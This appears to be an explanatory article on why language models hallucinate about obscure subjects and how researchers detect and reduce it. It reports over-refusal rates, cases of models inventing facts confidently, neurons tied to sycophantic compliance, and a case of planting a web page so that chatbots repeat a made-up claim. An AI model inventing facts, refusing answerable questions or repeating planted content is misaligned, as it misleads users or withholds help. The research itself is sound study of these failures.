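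Among the PopQA questions, the near-certain errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia articles get between 10 and 10,000 views a month, a range that includes many minor public figures. When Huang and colleagues asked again ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words, 68% of these errors came back as the same wrong answer.

This matters because a common way to detect guesses is to ask the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. Repeated asking revealed DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays. Huang and colleagues tested a version called semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning. They scored it by how often it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was 0.78 for pretrained models and 0.51 for post-trained ones.

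How much of this comes from the training itself is less clear than Huang and colleagues suggest. The pretrained models saw a few example questions and answers first, while the post-trained ones received each question in their usual chat format. When three post-trained models got the plain format instead, near-certain errors stayed between 4 and 14 times as common as in the pretrained versions. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the model's parameters explain most of the increase. Their own counts point the other way: removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. (The counts for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B in this comparison also differ from those in the main one, without an explanation.)

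The measure may have contributed to this. It averages the probability over all the words in an answer, so five words at 95% each score 95%, although their joint probability is only 77%. If the chat format led models to answer in fuller sentences, the predictable words in those sentences would raise the average even if the name was no more certain. But people use assistants in the chat format, so they encounter these errors whatever the cause.

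The five models are also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and companies rarely release pretrained versions of their leading models for comparison. Post-training doesn't have to encourage guessing. It can reward abstention directly, and Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate was measured after post-training.

### When models decline too much

A model can also abstain on questions it could have answered. To measure this, Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia, which nearly all developers use for training. They call any abstention on these questions a false refusal. The table compares the results with those for invented things. The share of wrong answers is calculated from their figures.

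| Model | Treated invented things as real | Wikipedia questions: declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7% | 57% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24% | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 53% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 8% | 17% | 75% |

Llama-3.1-405B looked best on questions about things that don't exist, but it declined more than half of the questions about real things, and Llama-3.1-8B declined five out of six of them. The pattern was the same in PhantomBench, where three of the models that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama-3.1-8B, also tended to abstain more on common ones.

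A "false" refusal does not always withhold a correct answer, because a model may not have learned a fact even if it is in Wikipedia. Out of every 100 questions, the later of the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models declined 32 fewer than the earlier one, and got 10 more right and 22 more wrong. If the later model differs mostly in being more willing to answer, about two thirds of the earlier model's extra refusals prevented an error, and one third withheld a correct answer.

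Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and how easily the user can look elsewhere. If a model declines to answer a question about a famous battle, the user can search for the answer in a few seconds. For a rare disease or a local statute, there may be few other sources, and an uncertain lead from the model could be useful if it came with a warning. In Giordano and Razniewski's test, GPT-5.4 returned empty lists for 32 of 100 real people, which also withheld any useful leads it could have given.

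The best current models still differ widely in how often they say they do not know. The AA-Omniscience net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so readers can work out the full results for three models from the figures Artificial Analysis published around the start of November 2026, together with the rate for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
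|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.) Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the page, but its hallucination rate comes to about 69%. Switching from it to Gemini 4 Carbon would lose about 9 right answers per hundred questions and avoid about 17 wrong ones. The two models are therefore equally useful when a wrong answer does about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess usually carries no penalty, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better for anything in which an error does at least as much harm as a right answer does good.

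A developer can sometimes reduce guessing without lowering accuracy. Artificial Analysis found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. Later that month, GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, with accuracy 8 points higher and a hallucination rate of 54% instead of 60%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

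## Evidence from inside the model

The tests described so far record only what a model writes. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also examine the calculations it makes before it starts to answer, and look for a signal that distinguishes a guess from a learned fact. The experiments on invented people hinted that such a signal exists, since Zucchet and colleagues' model was less confident about people who weren't in its training data than about those who were.

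### How researchers find a feature and test it

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Single neurons, the units that compute many of these numbers, are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a separate network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations by adding together a few patterns, called features, from a very large collection. Training penalises the network for using many features at once, so many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active.

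Such a label rests only on correlation, so researchers test it by turning the feature up or down while the model is running and checking whether the answer changes, which is called steering. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small commercial models. When given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model wrote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed its Texas features and activated its California features, it wrote "Sacramento".

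### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

The same study traced what happens when someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport a person plays. One of the names was Michael Batkin, which the model does not recognise. When the researchers had it continue a sentence about Batkin's sport without the chat format, it wrote "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and said it had no definite record of him.

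Lindsey and colleagues found two groups of features with opposing effects on the reply about Batkin. Features related to sport made the name of a sport more likely, while a group they labelled "can't answer" made an apology more likely and had the stronger effect. The chat format itself activates the "can't answer" features, so the model seems to abstain by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, strengthen the "can't answer" features.

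A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features specific to him. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". The researchers tested this explanation by artificially raising or lowering the activation of features.

| Question about | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
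| Batkin | None | Declines to name a sport |
| Batkin | "Known" features turned up | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" |
| Jordan | "Known answer" features turned down | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" features turned up | Still does not decline |

The last result was unexpected. Lindsey and colleagues also had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method satisfactorily explained about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases. The circuit therefore shows that such a mechanism can exist, but not how often it determines whether a model answers.

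"I don't know" features don't always indicate missing knowledge. In a preliminary result in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked it for the square root of 27. The features became active and the model replied that it didn't know, although it answered correctly when it wasn't given the role.

### A familiar name and the wrong paper

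Lindsey and colleagues also traced a real error to this circuit. They asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model declined to answer.

Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, but none were active for Batson. Turning these features down far enough in the Karpathy question made the model decline to answer, and turning them up in the Batson question made it give a false answer. The model probably recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed its default of declining to answer, but could not recall which papers he had written.

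This suggests that a half-known subject may be riskier than an unknown one. A person's name can appear often enough in the training text for a model to recognise it, while their birthday or list of publications hardly appears at all. The model then answers instead of abstaining, even though it hasn't learned the fact. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that near-certain errors were most common for subjects with moderately read Wikipedia articles. But the evidence from inside the model is a single traced error, and the argument applies only to models that usually abstain on unfamiliar names. Llama 4 Scout, for example, readily makes up facts about invented subjects.

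### Features for known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features for familiar and unfamiliar names in two small open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, before such features were found in Claude. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that were active for one group of names and rarely for the other.

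In the 2B model, a "known" feature responded to *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and an "unknown" feature responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Turning up the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

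Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model, but the features also affected the chat version. Post-training therefore probably taught the model to abstain by using a recognition mechanism it already had. That mechanism works partly by limiting how the model retrieves facts. Later layers normally retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and turning up the "unknown" feature reduced this attention.

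To get these results, however, the researchers added a pattern about twice as large as the activations. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether the features matter at the levels they normally reach. The original method raised Gemma 2 2B's abstention rate on unknown names from 33% to 79%. Setting the "unknown" feature near the top of its normal range, at the last token of the name, raised the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Pushing the feature far beyond that range at the same token added 12 points.

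They also asked the model about the same subjects using common and rare names, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. The model was 11.2 points more accurate with the common names. Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the question with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the "known" feature lowered it by 0.2 points. Those activations therefore contained the useful information, but the published "known" feature carried hardly any of it.

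Forcing a model to decline by turning up a feature is weaker evidence than it appears, because an extreme setting can trigger processes that ordinary questions never trigger. Che and Li did not test Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the same doubt applies because its features also needed large changes.

### Recognising a gap without abstaining

A model can represent a name as unfamiliar and still answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish people and cities, sorted into ten levels of popularity, and 240 invented ones. He trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to estimate each name's familiarity before the model began its answer.

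The probe separated real names from invented ones in all four model families, but its familiarity scores rose clearly with popularity only in the two families with extensive Polish training. In the other two, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, obscure real people scored almost the same as famous ones. Scores like these may help detect invented names but fail to flag most subjects with little training data.

The models also differed in whether they acted on the signal. Qwen3-14B answered questions about even the most obscure people, though only 16% of its answers were right for the most popular tenth of names. Gemma-4-12B was the only model that declined to answer without any intervention. Brzezinka could raise Gemma's refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, or lower it on unknown names from 73% to zero, by adding or subtracting a single familiarity pattern.

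Detecting an invented name can even make a model less likely to abstain. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues found an internal pattern that perfectly separated fictitious places, such as "Norlandia", from real ones. The same pattern made words that begin a refusal less likely.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for why models answer despite such signals. In ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they compared the scores, just before each reply, of the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention. The gap between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in every test. But on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the first word of an answer still scored higher.

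Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to about 5% of each model's components. The components that favoured answering acted in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the abstaining components a thousandfold hardly reduced the number of unsupported answers. In these models the tendency to answer builds up first, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku abstaining seems to be the default, so the circuit found in one model may not describe another. The study also used questions that had no definite answer or lacked a source passage. Such questions may be easier or harder to recognise than a question about an obscure person.

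### Neurons that predict hallucination

A model can recognise a name and still answer wrongly, so other researchers look for signs of the error itself. For *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected right and wrong answers to general trivia questions and trained a classifier to tell them apart by how much each neuron contributed. The training procedure favours classifiers that use few neurons, and this one kept fewer than one in a thousand. Gao and colleagues call these H-Neurons. They then tested the classifier, without retraining it, on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist. The table shows how often it was right, and the last column gives the results for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

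| Model | Trivia | Biomedical | Invented things | Invented things, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78% | 76% | 91% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81% | 70% | 87% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77% | 71% | 72% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% | 72% | 96% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% | 43% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 74% | 97% | 70% |

The classifier based on H-Neurons worked well on all three kinds of question in most models, but in Llama 3.1 8B it failed completely on questions about invented things. Even on trivia, it misjudged between about 17% and 30% of answers.

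When Gao and colleagues amplified these neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, such as that cats have feathers, to abandon correct answers when challenged, and to follow harmful instructions. The researchers suggest that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply with the user, and that inventing an answer is one result. The neurons also predicted errors in the pretrained versions of the models, so post-training probably did not create these neurons.

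Two later studies give different impressions of how far this generalises. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers in six fields, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the scale that Huang and colleagues used for semantic entropy, where 0.5 is no better than chance, the classifiers averaged 0.783 in their own field but only 0.563 in a different one. However, several of the fields had little to do with recalling facts, including moral judgements, the tone of financial news and security flaws in code. The study counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, so the drop may reflect different kinds of mistake leaving different traces in the model.

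Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested only factual questions and got better results. In Gemma 3 4B, the same kind of score was 0.811 for trivia, 0.974 for biomedical questions and 0.628 for general web questions. Classifiers trained on one set also did better than chance on the others. The original finding therefore seems to hold across sets of factual questions, though not equally well.

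The particular neurons seem to matter less. Of the 22 that Cavus and colleagues selected across the three sets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection, and the selection changed noticeably when they resampled the training data. No neuron appeared in all three sets. Many neurons seem to carry overlapping information, and the procedure picks a few of them somewhat arbitrarily.

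Switching off the selected H-Neurons had little effect on accuracy. In Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. More than half of the drop might therefore have happened with any neurons. If H-Neurons mainly caused false answers, switching them off might be expected to leave accuracy unchanged or improve it. The evidence that H-Neurons help detect errors is much stronger than the evidence that they cause them.

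### Errors that look like recall

A more basic objection is that these methods may detect whether a model is drawing on something it learned, which is different from whether the answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". A model that completes a sentence about his birthplace with "Chicago" is using a real association to give a false answer. (Their example of a true answer from the same association, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself false. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

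They separated such errors from blind guesses by stopping the model from using the subject's name and measuring how much its predicted answer changed. A wrong answer counted as an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. Llama 3 8B completed 12,293 factual sentences, giving 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. These proportions varied greatly with how many people read the subject's Wikipedia article.

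| Llama 3 8B | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, with a strong association | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, without one | 94% | 34% |

Errors were about twice as common for the least popular subjects, but nearly all of those errors were blind guesses. For the most popular subjects, about three errors in ten came from a strong association. These association errors were harder to detect. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best probe scored 0.93 at separating blind guesses from right answers, but only 0.69 for association errors. The probability the model gave its answer scored 0.86 for blind guesses, but was no better than chance for association errors, at 0.49.

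Cheang and colleagues found the same limit when they trained the model to decline. After training on examples of blind guesses, the model declined 82% of new blind guesses but only 28% of associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of them.

Some of this follows from the definition, since associated errors are the wrong answers that rely on the subject's name as heavily as right answers do. But associated errors also resembled right answers in other measurements, including how strongly early layers represented the name. The objection is therefore convincing for associated errors, which are a minority in this test. The results are more encouraging for people about whom a model has read almost nothing, since most wrong answers about them leave a detectable trace. Errors are harder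 to detect for people like Karpathy, whose names are familiar enough for a model to connect them with something plausible.

The test used short sentences that the model had to complete, so it doesn't show how these proportions would change in a full biography or with a model that could abstain. All the open models in these studies have 70 billion parameters or fewer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than two years old. Outside researchers can't run such experiments on the leading commercial models because they can't access the parameters. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that even if a developer with full access used their method and found no problem in a model, the result would be only weak evidence in a safety case, since the method could easily have missed one.

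## Trials of remedies

Unlike reading a model's internal states, asking it the same question twice doesn't require access to its parameters. If the answers disagree, as DeepSeek-V3's did about Kalai's birthday, the model is probably guessing. Other remedies include training the model to abstain or to state its confidence, and giving it documents to answer from.

### Answering twice

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple consistency check on four leading models, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then compared its two answers. If they agreed, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

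The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus score.

| Model | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check | Score | Score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
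| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For every 100 questions, the check removed about 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and about 7 of its right ones. But GPT-5 still answered 56 questions in 100 and got 14 of them wrong, or one in four. For Claude Opus 4.5, more than a third of the remaining answers were wrong.

Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. With a penalty of one point per error, the rule alone raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, slightly more than the check had, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.07 to 0.14, the same as the check. GPT-5 improved to 0.18 and Gemini 3 Pro only to 0.46. Adding the check to the stated rule raised all four scores further, to between 0.17 and 0.55. *I-CALM* (2026) presents a similar idea as a measure for deployed systems. It puts the payoffs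 for answering and abstaining in the prompt, which requires neither retraining nor access to the model's parameters.

The check also helped when errors carried no penalty, though the procedure was different. The prompt told the model to make its best guess, and the second step picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. This raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. Kalai and colleagues argue that when the rule is stated, a developer who wants a higher score has an incentive to adopt the check at every penalty they tried.

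At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though the stated rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores.

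### Errors that a model repeats

The probability that two independent answers agree is the sum of the squares of the probabilities of each possible answer. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 birthdays, two guesses match only once in 365 attempts, so checking for agreement catches almost every error. If it gives one wrong university 80% of the time, two answers match at least 64% of the time. Five answers would all name that university about 33% of the time, so asking more times catches more errors. But it also discards more right answers, because a right answer that the model gives 80% of the time passes the check no more often than a wrong one given just as often.

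Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that models repeat on every attempt. They had models answer each question 16 times, once with the most probable words and 15 times with some randomness, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

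Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, was good at detecting errors that varied between answers, scoring 0.82 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, largely by definition, since answers that all agree have no variation to measure. But the other detectors that Tan and colleagues tried, including one that used the model's internal states, also did worse on self-consistent errors.

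A second model can help catch errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On a subject with little training data, though, the second model may have learned no more than the first. Its answers would then differ from the first model's right answers as well as its wrong ones, and the check would avoid errors mainly by withholding nearly all answers.

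The check should therefore work best for people about whom a model has learned nothing, and for details with many possible values, such as birthdays. It should work less well when the model has learned just enough to favour one plausible answer. For example, it could easily guess the same nationality or university twice for a French researcher. Post-training may make this worse, since most of the near-certain errors that Huang and colleagues retested recurred unchanged.

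### Training a model to abstain

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the reward a model receives during reinforcement learning. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. At each step, the model produces several responses to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

If a group of responses includes a false date and "I don't know", a reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer scores the two equally, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. A three-level reward scores the abstention above the false date but below a right answer. In the trial, abstention became more common in groups with no right answer and less common in groups with at least one.

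Wei and colleagues trained two small open models this way and tested them on four sets of questions. Without documents to consult, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32.1% right answers and 53.1% wrong ones before training, and 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong after it. Qwen2.5-7B's right answers fell further, from 22.7% to 18.6%, but its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

Changing the reward for abstention changes the confidence threshold above which guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The next table shows this for Llama 3.1 8B, given retrieved documents, on CRAG, the question set used for training. The thresholds are calculated from the rewards, and the shares of right answers from the published scores.

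| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Going from the first row to the second loses about one right answer per hundred questions and avoids more than seven wrong ones. Going from the second to the third loses about six more right answers and avoids fewer than four more wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does considerably more harm than a right one does good.

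The hardest CRAG questions, which almost none of the tested methods could answer, are the closest these trials come to a low-data subject. The trained model abstained on 84.5% of them and answered the other 15.5% wrongly, while a version fine-tuned only to reproduce correct answers was wrong nearly every time. However, hard questions are not necessarily about obscure subjects, and the models again had documents to consult.

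Teaching a model to abstain can also make it decline many questions it could previously answer. Wei and colleagues compared their three-level reward with R-Tuning, which finds the questions that a model never answers correctly (here in 256 attempts) and fine-tunes it to reply "I don't know" to them. The original model had solved 83.0% of a set of mathematics problems unrelated to its training, but after R-Tuning it abstained on 91.3% of them. When trained with the three-level reward instead, it abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

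Another drawback of a fixed penalty is that it trains in a single threshold for every use. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead uses explicit confidence targets in training, and reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability. Model size may also matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

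Some methods use the model's consistency as the training signal. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), the model answers a question repeatedly and a program groups the answers by meaning. The model earns a reward for saying "sure" when its answer belongs to a large group and "unsure" when it belongs to a small one. The method beat competing methods in most tests, especially on kinds of question outside the training data. But if the model always repeats the same false answer, that answer forms a large group, so the reward would teach the model to say "sure".

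### Training a model to state its confidence

Abstaining withholds an uncertain answer that might have been useful as a lead. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer anyway and add a percentage that readers can rely on. Their reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade predictions. A right answer given with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one costs 1. With a stated confidence of 25%, a wrong answer costs only 0.06, but a right one earns just 0.44.

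If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the reported confidence q equals p, so the model does best by reporting honestly. The average is then p − p(1 − p), or p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

That second property is easy to lose. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which were perfectly calibrated but useless. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic one produced the same failure in a toy guessing game, though not on realistic questions.

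They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that came with passages of text, then tested it without passages on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They chose these benchmarks partly to probe overconfidence about obscure facts. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column shows how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

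| Questions | Training reward | Right | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correctness only | 12.4% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| SimpleQA | Correctness and confidence | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | Correctness only | 62.2% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| TriviaQA | Correctness and confidence | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |

The model trained only for correctness answered about one SimpleQA question in eight correctly but rated every answer as almost certain to be right. Training for confidence cut the calibration error by more than half, but the remaining error was large, and the model's confidence percentages only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The method worked much better on TriviaQA, where the model answered most questions correctly. At least in a model of this size, it therefore helps least on subjects where the model is often wrong, which is where readers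 most need it.

One SimpleQA question is who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained for correctness named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The model trained for confidence named "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and wrote in its analysis that he was not well known in oceanography. Both answers are false, and the second is useful only to a reader who sees the percentage and takes it seriously. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

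### Looking the answer up

Of these remedies, only retrieval can supply a fact the model lacks. Browsing greatly reduced errors in OpenAI's biography tests, but the people involved seem to have been easy to find online. Results were less favorable when Wei and colleagues gave documents to small models. The figures below are averages over the same four sets of questions.

| Model | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
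|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to abstain | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 22.7% | 61.4% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to abstain | 18.6% | 12.9% | 37.6% | 14.6% |

Documents helped the original Llama model to more right answers but did not reduce its wrong ones. It abstained on 14.8% of questions without documents and on only 8.2% with them, so having something to read apparently made it readier to answer whether or not the text contained the fact. Once trained to abstain, the same model gained 13 right answers per hundred questions from the documents, and its errors fell slightly. The two remedies work better together than retrieval does alone. (The researchers supplied the documents with each question, so these figures don't show how well the models would have searched for themselves.)

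*CalibraRL* (2026) trains models for this combination, to answer from supplied documents or say "I don't know". It measures confidence as the average probability of the words in the answer, which requires one attempt instead of many. Predictable words can inflate this measure, as they may have done in Huang and colleagues' counts.

Retrieval depends on what people have written, so a shortage of documents weakens it too. Some facts are not online at all, such as the unlisted birthday that Kalai and colleagues give as an example. Perhaps more often, a search finds pages about the right person that leave out the detail in question. Damani and colleagues created this situation by removing the relevant paragraphs from some of their questions. One question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the remaining eight paragraphs only described films and a television episode in which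 he appeared. Many of the films were French or Italian, so the model reasonably inferred the answer "French". The reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French".

The confidence training worked better when information was missing from the supplied documents than when it was missing from the model's memory. The document test set kept both relevant paragraphs for a third of its questions, one for another third and neither for the rest. The model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.80 on this set, compared with 0.60 on SimpleQA. The model had trained on questions of this type, which probably explains part of the difference. It is also easier to notice that a date is missing from a supplied text than to recognize that you never learned it.

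Another problem is that a search for a name can return pages about different people who share it. Nearly all the pages for Einstein are about the physicist, but most of those for a little-known dentist might be about a footballer with the same name, and the system has few details with which to tell the two apart. If it merges them, the resulting biography can be false even if every statement in it comes from a real page. Searching could correct a mix-up like GPT-4's over the two books called *Choke*, or introduce a new one, depending on which pages come first.

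When only one page covers a subject, no second source can contradict it. If a university's website gives the wrong year for a professor's doctorate, a model that copies the year will be wrong. The same error about a head of state would conflict with hundreds of other pages. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that retrieved documents can contain false information and mislead the model. Training a model to follow its documents more closely would not solve this.

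### An invented hot-dog champion

Someone can also deliberately publish the only page on a subject. Early in 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain heard that people were changing what chatbots said by publishing articles on their own websites. He then published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal site, which gets little traffic, as he describes in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The article stated that competitive hot-dog eating was very popular among technology journalists and based its ranking on a recent contest in South Dakota.

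Germain had made up the contest and put himself at the top. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), which summarises his BBC article, some of the other competitors were invented, and the rest were real journalists who had given permission. The page took him 20 minutes to write. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were confidently repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

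The trick worked because the subject was obscure. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google recorded practically no searches for the topic, which made it easy to dominate. A false page about Einstein's birthday would have to compete with thousands of correct ones. Most private individuals, like the hot-dog contest, have few pages written about them, so one page by a rival or a resentful acquaintance might be enough to change what a chatbot says about them.

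This is a single case, which Germain tested himself, and it concerns a harmless joke. It doesn't show how often planted pages succeed, or that Claude would reject a less absurd one. But it reveals a weakness that the other remedies may not cover. A system that answers twice would probably find the same page both times and give the same answer. Comparing ChatGPT with Gemini would not have exposed the hoax either, since both repeated the claim, though comparing either of them with Claude would have revealed a disagreement. Tan and colleagues found that models answering from memory rarely share their most persistent errors, but models that search the web can make the same error because they found the same page.

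### Coverage, time and money

The figures below for each remedy's drawbacks come from different models and questions, so they are only rough. The retrieval row compares the original small models with and without documents.

| Remedy | Right answers lost per 100 questions | Added work for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Answering twice | 3 to 13 | A second answer and a comparison |
| Training to abstain | 1 to 4 | None, once training is complete |
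| Training to state confidence | About 1 on familiar question types, none on average elsewhere | Two to three times as much text to generate |
| Retrieval | None (it added 6 to 16) | A search, and documents to process |

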